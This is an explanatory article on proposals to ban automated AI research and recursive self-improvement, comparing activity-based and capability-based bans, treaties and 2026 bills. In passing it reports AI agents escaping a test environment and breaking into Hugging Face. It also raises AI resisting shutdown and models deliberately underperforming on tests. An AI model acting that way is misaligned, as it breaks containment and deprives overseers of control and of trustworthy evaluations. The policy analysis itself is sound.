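# Banning automated AI research and recursive self-improvement as a way to prevent superintelligence

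## What would it mean to ban AI from improving AI?

Automated AI research is research in which AI systems design, code, run or judge the experiments that produce new AI systems. If the new systems then help to build better ones, and those help to build better ones again, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some people who want to prevent superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) propose to ban RSI, or the automated research that contributes to it, because they fear that RSI would accelerate. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, explains in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that AI works much faster than people do, so each share of the research that passes to AI shortens the wait for the next model.

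Any law that bans AI from improving AI has to specify which steps in building an AI system a machine may not do.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its core is a neural network, in effect a formula with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. The training program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct answer more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming.

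Post-training turns this predictor of text into something that follows instructions and finishes tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Salvaggio, who is sceptical about RSI, argues that progress on problems a machine can mark therefore does not imply progress on the rest of what research requires.

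Developers keep changing the recipe for both stages based on experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers devise an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. Evaluation continues throughout, because developers learn nothing from an experiment if they cannot tell whether the change helped.

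In machine learning, a machine has always adjusted the model's parameters, so a ban that covered this would ban machine learning altogether. The work around it has increasingly shifted from people to AI. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this shift. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Then they asked chatbots for snippets and pasted them in. From 2025, coding agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own, wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude also now checks proposed changes for defects before they are merged, and in some of the company's measurements, another instance of Claude decides whether an agent's session succeeded.

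AI agents help with some parts of AI research more than others. OpenAI sorted its own agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The list has six phases: decide what to work on, design the idea, build the code and data, run the training, analyse the results, and communicate them. In January 2026 the agents' output was mainly code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to drop a project takes one line, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

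### The ladder of automation

The handover of AI research to AI can be divided into four levels. At the lowest, AI is an assistant that writes a function or explains something when a person asks, and the person does the rest.

The next level up is an agent that completes a delegated task. Anthropic gives an example in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, and left it to work out a fix. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports a smaller example. As an ordinary user, he asked a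 commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. It did so from that single prompt and then, when he asked, began trying to improve the result. The model was poor, as he expected, because quality depends heavily on scale and the system had very little computing power.

The next rung is an agent that runs a whole research project, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, and deciding from the results what to try next. In a case published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800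 cumulative hours of work. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Salvaggio describes a test without such a convenient score, whose designers gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed. Both results would make sense if agents can already run a project when someone has defined success for them, but struggle when they must define it themselves.

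At the top is the system that designs and builds its successor with no human work at all.

Epoch AI has a finer scale for the same thing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale grades each task separately, so a system that reached AL5 at repairing crashed training jobs would still be far from designing its successor.

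As of late 2026, no AI system was known outside the companies to do AI research entirely on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced metrics for this in September. Mint reports that in the first results, for August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October paper for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the closest outside look, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using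 AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found human researchers still in control and using AI mostly as a research assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### From Good's machine to today's usage

The idea that AI could improve AI dates to 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

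In Good's argument, the machine is already superintelligent when the loop starts. Later writers argued that the loop could start earlier and lead to superintelligence, and the case for a ban depends on their version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, wrote of a "seed AI", a system that starts with only enough skill to begin improving itself. By 2008, people in the field were saying that such an AI would "foom", as Der Spiegel (2026) notes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the speed of such a takeoff one of its central questions. If a modest system can start the loop, a ban on the loop can take effect while systems are still modest, whereas in Good's version it would come too late.

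Frontier models do not improve by rewriting their own code, as early accounts of self-improvement often imagined. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, instead describes a current AI creating a better one, its child, which creates its own child, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a broader loop that can include AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computers. The loop is defined by the gains of one cycle adding to the capacity for the next, and more AI involvement does not by itself establish that this is happening. On this account, the thing that improves is closer to a laboratory than to a program, which makes it harder for lawmakers to specify what a ban covers.

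Conitzer writes that the idea of AI improving AI stayed theoretical for over half a century and then became a business plan within a few years. The companies that took it up disagree on what it means. CityNews reports that some count any feedback from AI that helps improve models, while others count only AI that improves models fully autonomously.

Anthropic uses the narrow sense. It defines RSI as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree. It reports its "progress toward RSI" and reserves "full RSI" for the far end of the scale. In a statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, it claimed to see "early signs" of RSI in the systems of the day. In the broad sense, RSI is hardly new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have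 for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Some researchers use the term even more broadly. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, notes that the term now also covers loops that improve an agent's prompts, tools or memory while the underlying model stays unchanged.

The effect of a ban would depend on which definition it used. A law against RSI in the broad sense would put the leading developers in breach on the day it took effect, while a law against only the fully autonomous loop would forbid something that no one is known to have done and permit every step leading up to it. There is no obvious place to draw the line between the two. In October 2026 Conitzer sat in a working group on the conditions for going ahead with RSI, and its members soon found that they had to define it. Does it count if humans only supply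 more hardware, or only approve the steps that the AI proposes? He doubts that such approval would mean much once the AI argues its case better than the approver can judge it. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that if responsibility passes to AI gradually, there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

### Activity lines and capability lines

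A law can try to prevent a danger by forbidding what people do (an activity line) or what a finished product can do (a capability line). A ban on holding a phone while driving is an activity line. The driver breaks the rule by picking up the phone, even if no crash would have followed, and a police officer only needs to see the phone. European rules for electric bicycles use a capability line. They treat an electric bicycle as an ordinary bicycle only if its motor stops helping at 25 kilometres an hour, regardless of how the maker built it, and an inspector has to test the bicycle itself.

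A ban could forbid developers from using AI to advance AI, or it could forbid systems with a certain capability, such as outperforming the best human experts in nearly every field. A ban on the activity can apply before a dangerous system exists, but it would also prohibit a good deal of harmless work, just as a ban on using a phone while driving applies to drivers who would have arrived safely.

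A rule can also be based on AI's measured effect on research. Anthropic has set itself such a threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches this threshold, but it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Such thresholds are hard to apply because the speedup is hard to measure. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR's evaluators could not say for certain whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Their best estimate for October 2026 was a doubling of the pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

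A ban would have to meet four tests. One is that its definition is clear enough for two inspectors looking at the same laboratory to agree on whether it has broken the rule. The crashed training jobs are a hard case because Claude was only fixing a fault, but the fault was in the system that trains new models.

A ban must also stop superintelligence or delay it by a long time, as its supporters want, even after developers have adapted, which they do quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%, but a rise in similar work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This was one company following its own rules, but anyone designing a legal ban would have to expect developers to shift computing power from banned work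 to permitted work in the same way.

A ban on automated AI research would also ban automated safety research, unless someone can write an exemption that works. Anthropic's agents spent those 800 hours on a safety problem, and OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

The last test is observability, or whether an outsider could detect a breach. Anthropic itself says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much of the work AI does. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, published its conclusions without most of the evidence it found most informative, because it had agreed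 that Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

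## Why forbid an activity instead of forbidding superintelligence?

If superintelligence is the danger, the obvious law is one that forbids superintelligence. Supporters of an activity line think that such a law would act too late, and that developers could not tell when they were about to break it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody breaks a ban on an outcome until the outcome exists.
2. Developers cannot know before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence.
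3. Criminal law needs conduct that a person can recognise as forbidden.
4. Activities leave traces before the harm happens.

Therefore, a law meant to prevent superintelligence should forbid the activity that leads to it, in this case automated AI research.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), an essay by a corporate lawyer named Katalina on the forum LessWrong, makes much of the legal case against defining a ban by its outcome. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The essay supports some of the premises behind banning an activity, but it doesn't call for such a ban. It calls for bans on "precursor capabilities", which are abilities a system would need before it could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself or acquiring resources on a large scale.

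### Would a ban on the outcome come too late?

The essay criticizes proposals that define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A court couldn't apply that definition with confidence until the extinction had happened, and by then no court would exist. A commenter objected that most proposals instead limit training compute or chips, and Katalina conceded that the criticism applies more to campaigners' language than to all of the proposals.

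However, a superintelligence able to cause extinction may not have done any harm yet, and the law could still act before it does. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). That only helps if people can still destroy it. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced a similar bill in the UK, told Parliament that a superintelligence could resist attempts to shut it down, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026). If he is right, a ban that applies only once the system exists is close to worthless. Otherwise, the first premise is much weaker.

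A ban on superintelligence can also punish people for trying to build it. The campaign group ControlAI's draft UK law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (2026), would make it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence, or to act with reckless disregard of the risk of developing it. A developer could break this law years before any superintelligence existed.

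A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce if prosecutors must prove that a developer intended to build it. Some AI companies say openly that this is their goal, but they would presumably stop saying so if it were a crime. A company could then claim, perhaps truthfully, that it was building a better programming assistant. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses this problem by including limits on an activity, training, in its ban on superintelligence. If a developer exceeds those limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that the developer was aiming for superintelligence, so a prosecutor needs to prove only the unauthorised training.

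### Driving toward a cliff in fog

The second premise is that no one can foresee exactly when AI development will become dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it is sensible to brake early. Scher works on treaty proposals at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft treaty gives the same uncertainty as its reason for banning steps toward superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself.

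One commenter on the lawyer's essay thought that the amount of warning before superintelligence depends on where the next big gains come from. If superintelligence requires training runs ten or a thousand times larger than today's, governments can cap runs well below the dangerous size. If it requires a new method, there may be little warning. The commenter's example was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The commenter said that university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced its first such model. Another commenter was more hopeful and suggested that developers could test each new design at small scale and extrapolate to the size at which it would become dangerous, but worried that models might deliberately do badly on tests, which would make the extrapolation unreliable.

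So it is plausible that nobody knows where the danger begins. That is a reason for the law to leave a wide margin, but a limit on capability can provide one as well as a ban on an activity can. Some campaigners, for instance, want to halt AI at its current level of capability.

Automated AI research stands out because it could speed up AI progress, and the more it does, the stronger the case for restricting the research itself. Suppose inspectors test the leading models every six months. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, models improve twice as much between tests, and a safety margin that would have lasted two years lasts one.

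### What an engineer can know

*What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024), a forum post by TsviBT, asked whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is a problem, given that the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Katalina's essay answers that society can absorb the mistakes such definitions cause in ordinary cases. If a court wrongly calls a murder manslaughter, the result is tragic, but civilisation survives.

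Vague rules are also easier to evade. Multinational companies push tax avoidance to the edge of illegality, and Katalina roughly estimates that they get away with 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. Katalina expected a ban on AGI to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines that companies can treat as a cost of doing business.

The bills of 2026 are much harsher, with prison terms of up to 20 years in the US bill and up to life in the UK draft. This addresses the worry about weak penalties but makes clarity more important, because an engineer who could go to prison for life ought to be able to tell whether today's work is a crime. Under a capability line, the engineer often can't tell. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By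 the time they introduced it on 23 September, the system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). A model that only equalled people at a broad range of tasks would meet the first description but not the second. Even with perfect wording, the engineer would have to predict how a model will perform before training it.

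An activity is easier to recognise than superintelligence. In clear cases, the engineer knows whether an AI agent is choosing and running the experiments. Borderline cases, such as the agent that repaired Anthropic's crashed training jobs, raise the separate problem of how precisely a law can define the activity.

Criminal law doesn't always need bright lines, however. The UK draft's test for recklessness is what a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have done, and courts routinely apply tests like that. A commenter who works in Tokyo defended vague rules, saying that in their experience Japan's tax authority keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes companies that violate the spirit of the law. The commenter added that it also publishes answers to companies' questions, so honest firms know roughly where they stand. Katalina doubted that this would work against companies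 that can move their most dangerous projects to another country. The commenter replied that any global ban needs global enforcement, however it is worded, which seems right. Forbidding an activity gives people clearer notice of what is illegal than a vaguer law does, but a respected regulator with wide discretion could make up some of the difference.

### Traces

The fourth premise holds better for some activities than for others. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium or large town. But his treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and he calls verifying that restriction one of the plan's weak points.

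Automated AI research is partly observable. Unlike human researchers, AI agents need chips to think, and they usually leave logs of what they did. But most of this evidence is inside the company. From outside, chips that run research agents may look much like chips that answer customers' questions.

### Two laws that forbid precursors

Drink-driving law shows that a precursor rule can work well. Before 1967, a British prosecutor had to prove that alcohol had impaired the driver. Parliament then set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and driving above it became an offence even if the driver stayed in lane. Drivers cannot feel their exact blood alcohol level, but they can avoid the offence by not drinking before they drive. The police can check the level with a quick breath test.

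The alcohol limit for drivers also had good evidence behind it. Researchers had compared drivers who crashed with drivers who did not, so they knew roughly how the risk rose with each drink. Nobody has comparable data on AI research, because nobody has observed it producing superintelligence. A legislator who bans automated AI research has to rely on theory about where it leads.

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a problem more like the one in AI, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and also to make mustard gas. The convention therefore lists dangerous chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. It restricts chemicals in the first schedule, such as the nerve agent sarin, to tiny quantities for a few purposes such as medical research and protection. For chemicals with more commercial uses, factories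 above certain thresholds must declare their work and accept inspections. According to the notes to the draft treaty, the convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, and a permanent organisation carries out the inspections.

For most of the chemicals it lists, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for monitoring precursors, though people sometimes cite it as a precedent for banning them. A factory can make tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, as long as inspectors can see where it goes. This works because the two uses have different purposes. Purpose is a much less useful test in AI. Scher notes that the more powerful an AI system is, the more dangerous it is, so a company with an entirely commercial purpose could still build the superintelligence that the law is meant to prevent.

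### The trouble with stand-ins

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if the activity is also closely enough tied to the danger. The law would forbid a precursor as a stand-in for the danger itself, so if the connection is loose, it will punish harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct that takes another form.

One commenter on the lawyer's essay gave the US ban on assault weapons as an example. Lawmakers wanted fewer gun deaths but also wanted hunters to keep their rifles, so they needed to identify features that distinguished weapons of war. The commenter said that many of the features they chose were cosmetic, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Katalina, answering an earlier comment about the same ban, had pointed out that it at least listed models, features and magazine sizes, which made it usable as law. Both points seem fair, because a rule can be clear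 and still target the wrong thing.

A ban on automated AI research would cover harmless work, such as an agent fixing a minor bug in a small academic model. It could also miss dangerous work, such as human researchers finding the decisive method themselves or someone reaching superintelligence by another route. Companies would also look for substitutes for the banned research. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its most capable class of models in August 2026, work on other models soon replaced most of the lost computing.

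Critics object that capability limits, like activity bans, would forbid harmless conduct. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a Washington think tank, opposes the US bill on the ground that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science. An activity ban gives up more of the potential benefits, though, because it forbids research even when the resulting system would have been safe.

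One answer is to start with a rule that is too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves. One commenter even proposed that the law treat every system as AGI unless its developer can verify that it can't be AGI. Another pointed out that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would cover a glass of tap water. A broad rule is tolerable if regulators narrow it quickly, but regulators who fear catastrophe have little reason to do so.

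### Combining the two lines

Another commenter suggested that the US and China publish a long list of forbidden activities and add that any new way of building superintelligence is also forbidden. Katalina worried that company lawyers would look for ways around the written text. But the laws on drink-driving and chemical weapons both combine specific rules with a general one. Britain kept a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink, which covers a driver who is under the limit but plainly drunk. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, whether or not the treaty's schedules list it. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules did not yet include that family of chemicals, but its use as a weapon was already illegal.

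ControlAI's draft law bans the development of superintelligence, which it defines by capability, and separately bans automated AI research. For the second offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that a developer intentionally did the research, but not that the developer wanted superintelligence. The research ban lets authorities act early, on facts they can prove. The superintelligence ban covers routes to superintelligence that the drafters did not foresee, and courts and regulators can see from it what the research ban is for.

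Lawmakers could also ban systems that are able to do AI research, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Greg Casar said the US bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which is close to the precursor capabilities Katalina has in mind. But this capacity is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Vincent Conitzer got a commercial AI system to train a small language model with a single prompt, so a strict version of this ban might cover products already on sale. A ban on the activity would let a hospital use a model to write its software but forbid a developer from using the same model to design a successor.

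Adding a capability ban to an activity ban closes gaps, but the activity ban still stops harmless work. To allow that work, a law would have to forbid the activity only when it involves a certain level of capability, much as drink-driving law punishes driving only when the driver has been drinking. It might, for example, forbid automated research only on models above a certain size or capability. Developers could then let AI agents experiment freely on small models and have people apply the discoveries to large ones, so each exemption for harmless research would also create a way around the ban.

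## What do the existing proposals forbid?

Proposals to ban self-improving AI differ in what they forbid. Some would forbid only self-improvement that runs without any human work. Others would forbid AI systems from doing AI research even under supervision. One draft treaty restricts research into better AI no matter who does it, so a mathematician working on paper could violate it. None of these proposals was law by mid-November 2026.

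### Early drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early treaty draft, aims to prevent superintelligence by limiting computing power, but does not restrict research. It would have states forbid any AI system whose training takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. The draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

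Andrea Miotti, who later headed ControlAI, defined an "algorithmic improvement" in the draft as an advance in methods that makes advanced AI cheaper to develop or more capable. The draft would not commit states to forbidding such improvements or to preventing AI from making them. States would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected would have to come down as methods improved.

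A compute cap of this kind has to keep falling as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, the cap must drop by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years, from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP. The draft originally did not restrict developers below that level. If AI agents doubled the speed of research, the cap would reach 10²¹ FLOP in five years.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement that set red lines for AI. One of them rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve this and help with it. This red line also covers AI systems that create new systems of equal or greater ability.

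Taken literally, the Beijing wording forbids any model that could improve itself unaided, even if its developer never lets it try. But it allows a developer to have AI do any amount of the work, as long as staff approve each step and help with it. The statement has no legal force, and its signatories did not have to decide how well a person must understand a proposal before approving it.

Governments have been slow to turn such principles into law. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking for binding limits by the end of 2026. No agreement on such limits existed on 7 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

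*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's October 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, includes the condition "no AIs improving AIs". The group's 2026 draft UK law would make automated AI research a criminal offence. Both would still allow people to do AI research themselves, as long as they were not working towards superintelligence.

### A treaty that restricts human researchers too

The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes furthest. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* designates five categories of work as Restricted Research:

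1. Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use.
2. Methods for training AI on scattered computers, or on widely available or consumer hardware.
3. Research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

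The list applies whether a human or an AI does the work. Someone who invents a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) is doing Restricted Research even if no AI helped.

Better training methods lead most directly to superintelligence. The treaty bans much of the rest of the list to protect its enforcement, which relies on finding and monitoring AI chips. Frontier training currently takes thousands of these chips. If someone found a way to do it on ordinary gaming computers, or invented a new kind of AI that needed few chips, inspectors would no longer know where to look. Better chips would let a developer do the same amount of training with fewer of them.

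*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's agreement at length, calls the research restrictions "narrowly targeted". That description is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes designing more efficient AI chips. Chip companies do this as ordinary work, often mainly to lower the electricity bill.

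The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty restricts methods broadly but leaves one gap. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include network design, training algorithms, the selection and generation of data, ways of dividing the work among chips, and post-training. The definition excludes anything that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The treaty would therefore allow an agent to keep improving by rewriting its own instructions or taking better notes on its past mistakes, although some researchers already call such loops recursive self-improvement.

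Automated research is one of the reasons for the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because they think a feedback loop could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Article VIII does not single out automated research, but a separate rule for machines would add little to a ban that already applies to everyone.

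MIRI's agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as Miotti's, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took roughly four times the compute the cap would allow. If the research ban stopped training methods from improving, the cap would not have to keep falling, because later models trained at that limit would be about as capable as those trained on the day the treaty took effect.

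Article VIII lets a new international agency decide what to ban. The agency's Research Controls division would classify all Restricted Research as either Controlled or Banned. Controlled work could continue, but the country where it happens would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Countries would have to prohibit and prevent Banned work. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could move it as conditions changed.

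This flexibility is useful because nobody can list in advance every method that might matter. But governments would be agreeing to a prohibition without yet knowing what it covered. If the division classed most work on methods as Controlled, the treaty would amount to a reporting system, while stricter classifications could shut down much of academic machine learning.

The treaty also forbids countries from assisting Banned Research, and it counts teaching and publishing as assistance, along with funding, hosting and supervising. In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing would raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. The annotations cite the "born secret" doctrine of American atomic law, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*,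 from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

Article VIII sets no prison terms or fines and leaves domestic enforcement to each government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### The calls of 2026

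In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to MeriTalk, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta as reasons for his bill.

A ban on automated AI research would not have stopped the agents in the July incident, because they were taking a test, not building a better model. The incident still supports such a ban indirectly, because a company that cannot keep agents inside a test may also lose control of agents that are building its next model.

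Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he thinks AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. The ban should be easier for companies to accept because none is known to be doing this today.

Bengio does not treat this ban as enough. He told AFP on 15 September that the world must manage AI through institutions and treaties, as it does nuclear weapons (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times).

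On 28 September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a bill to temporarily ban recursive AI. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, calls the bill the Human Control Over AI Act and reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes its target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. If the bill requires both, a system that built a better successor but kept its objectives fixed would fall outside the ban. The reporter may have worded this loosely, but a drafter would have to choose whether the ban requires both abilities or just one.

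Under Khanna's plan, as Common Dreams describes it, criminal penalties would apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These acts are easier to prove than self-improvement. A new federal agency would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, giving it some chance of detecting violations.

Some reports also describe a bill for a five-year moratorium on AI-built AI. Its existence is unconfirmed, and September's coverage of the Khanna and Sanders bills does not mention it. Both of those bills tie the end of their temporary restrictions to new federal rules, not to a fixed number of years.

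Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for less than a ban. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that his letter of 14 September went to countries and AI developers. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he wrote that, as a precaution, companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement in frontier AI until research has made it safe. A company could claim to comply by cutting back a little, and could decide for itself when the research was complete.

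Türk addressed his request about self-improvement to the companies themselves, but he wanted states to impose other requirements on them, such as reporting serious incidents and independent checks on what AI agents can do. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in the same letter. That criticism applies to his own request to the companies.

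The Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), took up Türk's wording in *We must pressure AI companies*. On 28 September, he asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, in response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models. Such pressure is weaker than a law, though Brakel also called for independent, binding oversight of AI in general.

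The Future of Life Institute was using stronger language by November. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on the 18th, promoted a statement against the company signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, among others. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, said Anthropic should stop its drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and push for binding legislation to make its competitors stop too.

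The scope of Aguirre's demand depends on what counts as the drive. Under Anthropic's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement, the company had nothing to stop. Aguirre presumably meant the work that leads there, including the growing share of research that Anthropic assigns to Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in September that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", so both sides accept that stopping is an option but disagree about whether Anthropic should stop before its rivals have to.

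### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and his House co-sponsor, Texas Democrat Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban it on 23 September. Casar said on a press call that day that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

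But the sponsors' list of the bill's main provisions, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, contains no separate ban on recursive self-improvement. Any ban on automated AI research would have to come from one of three broader measures. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would then supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The list's examples of these are resisting shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks, and Casar's accompanying statement adds developing new AI in place of humans.

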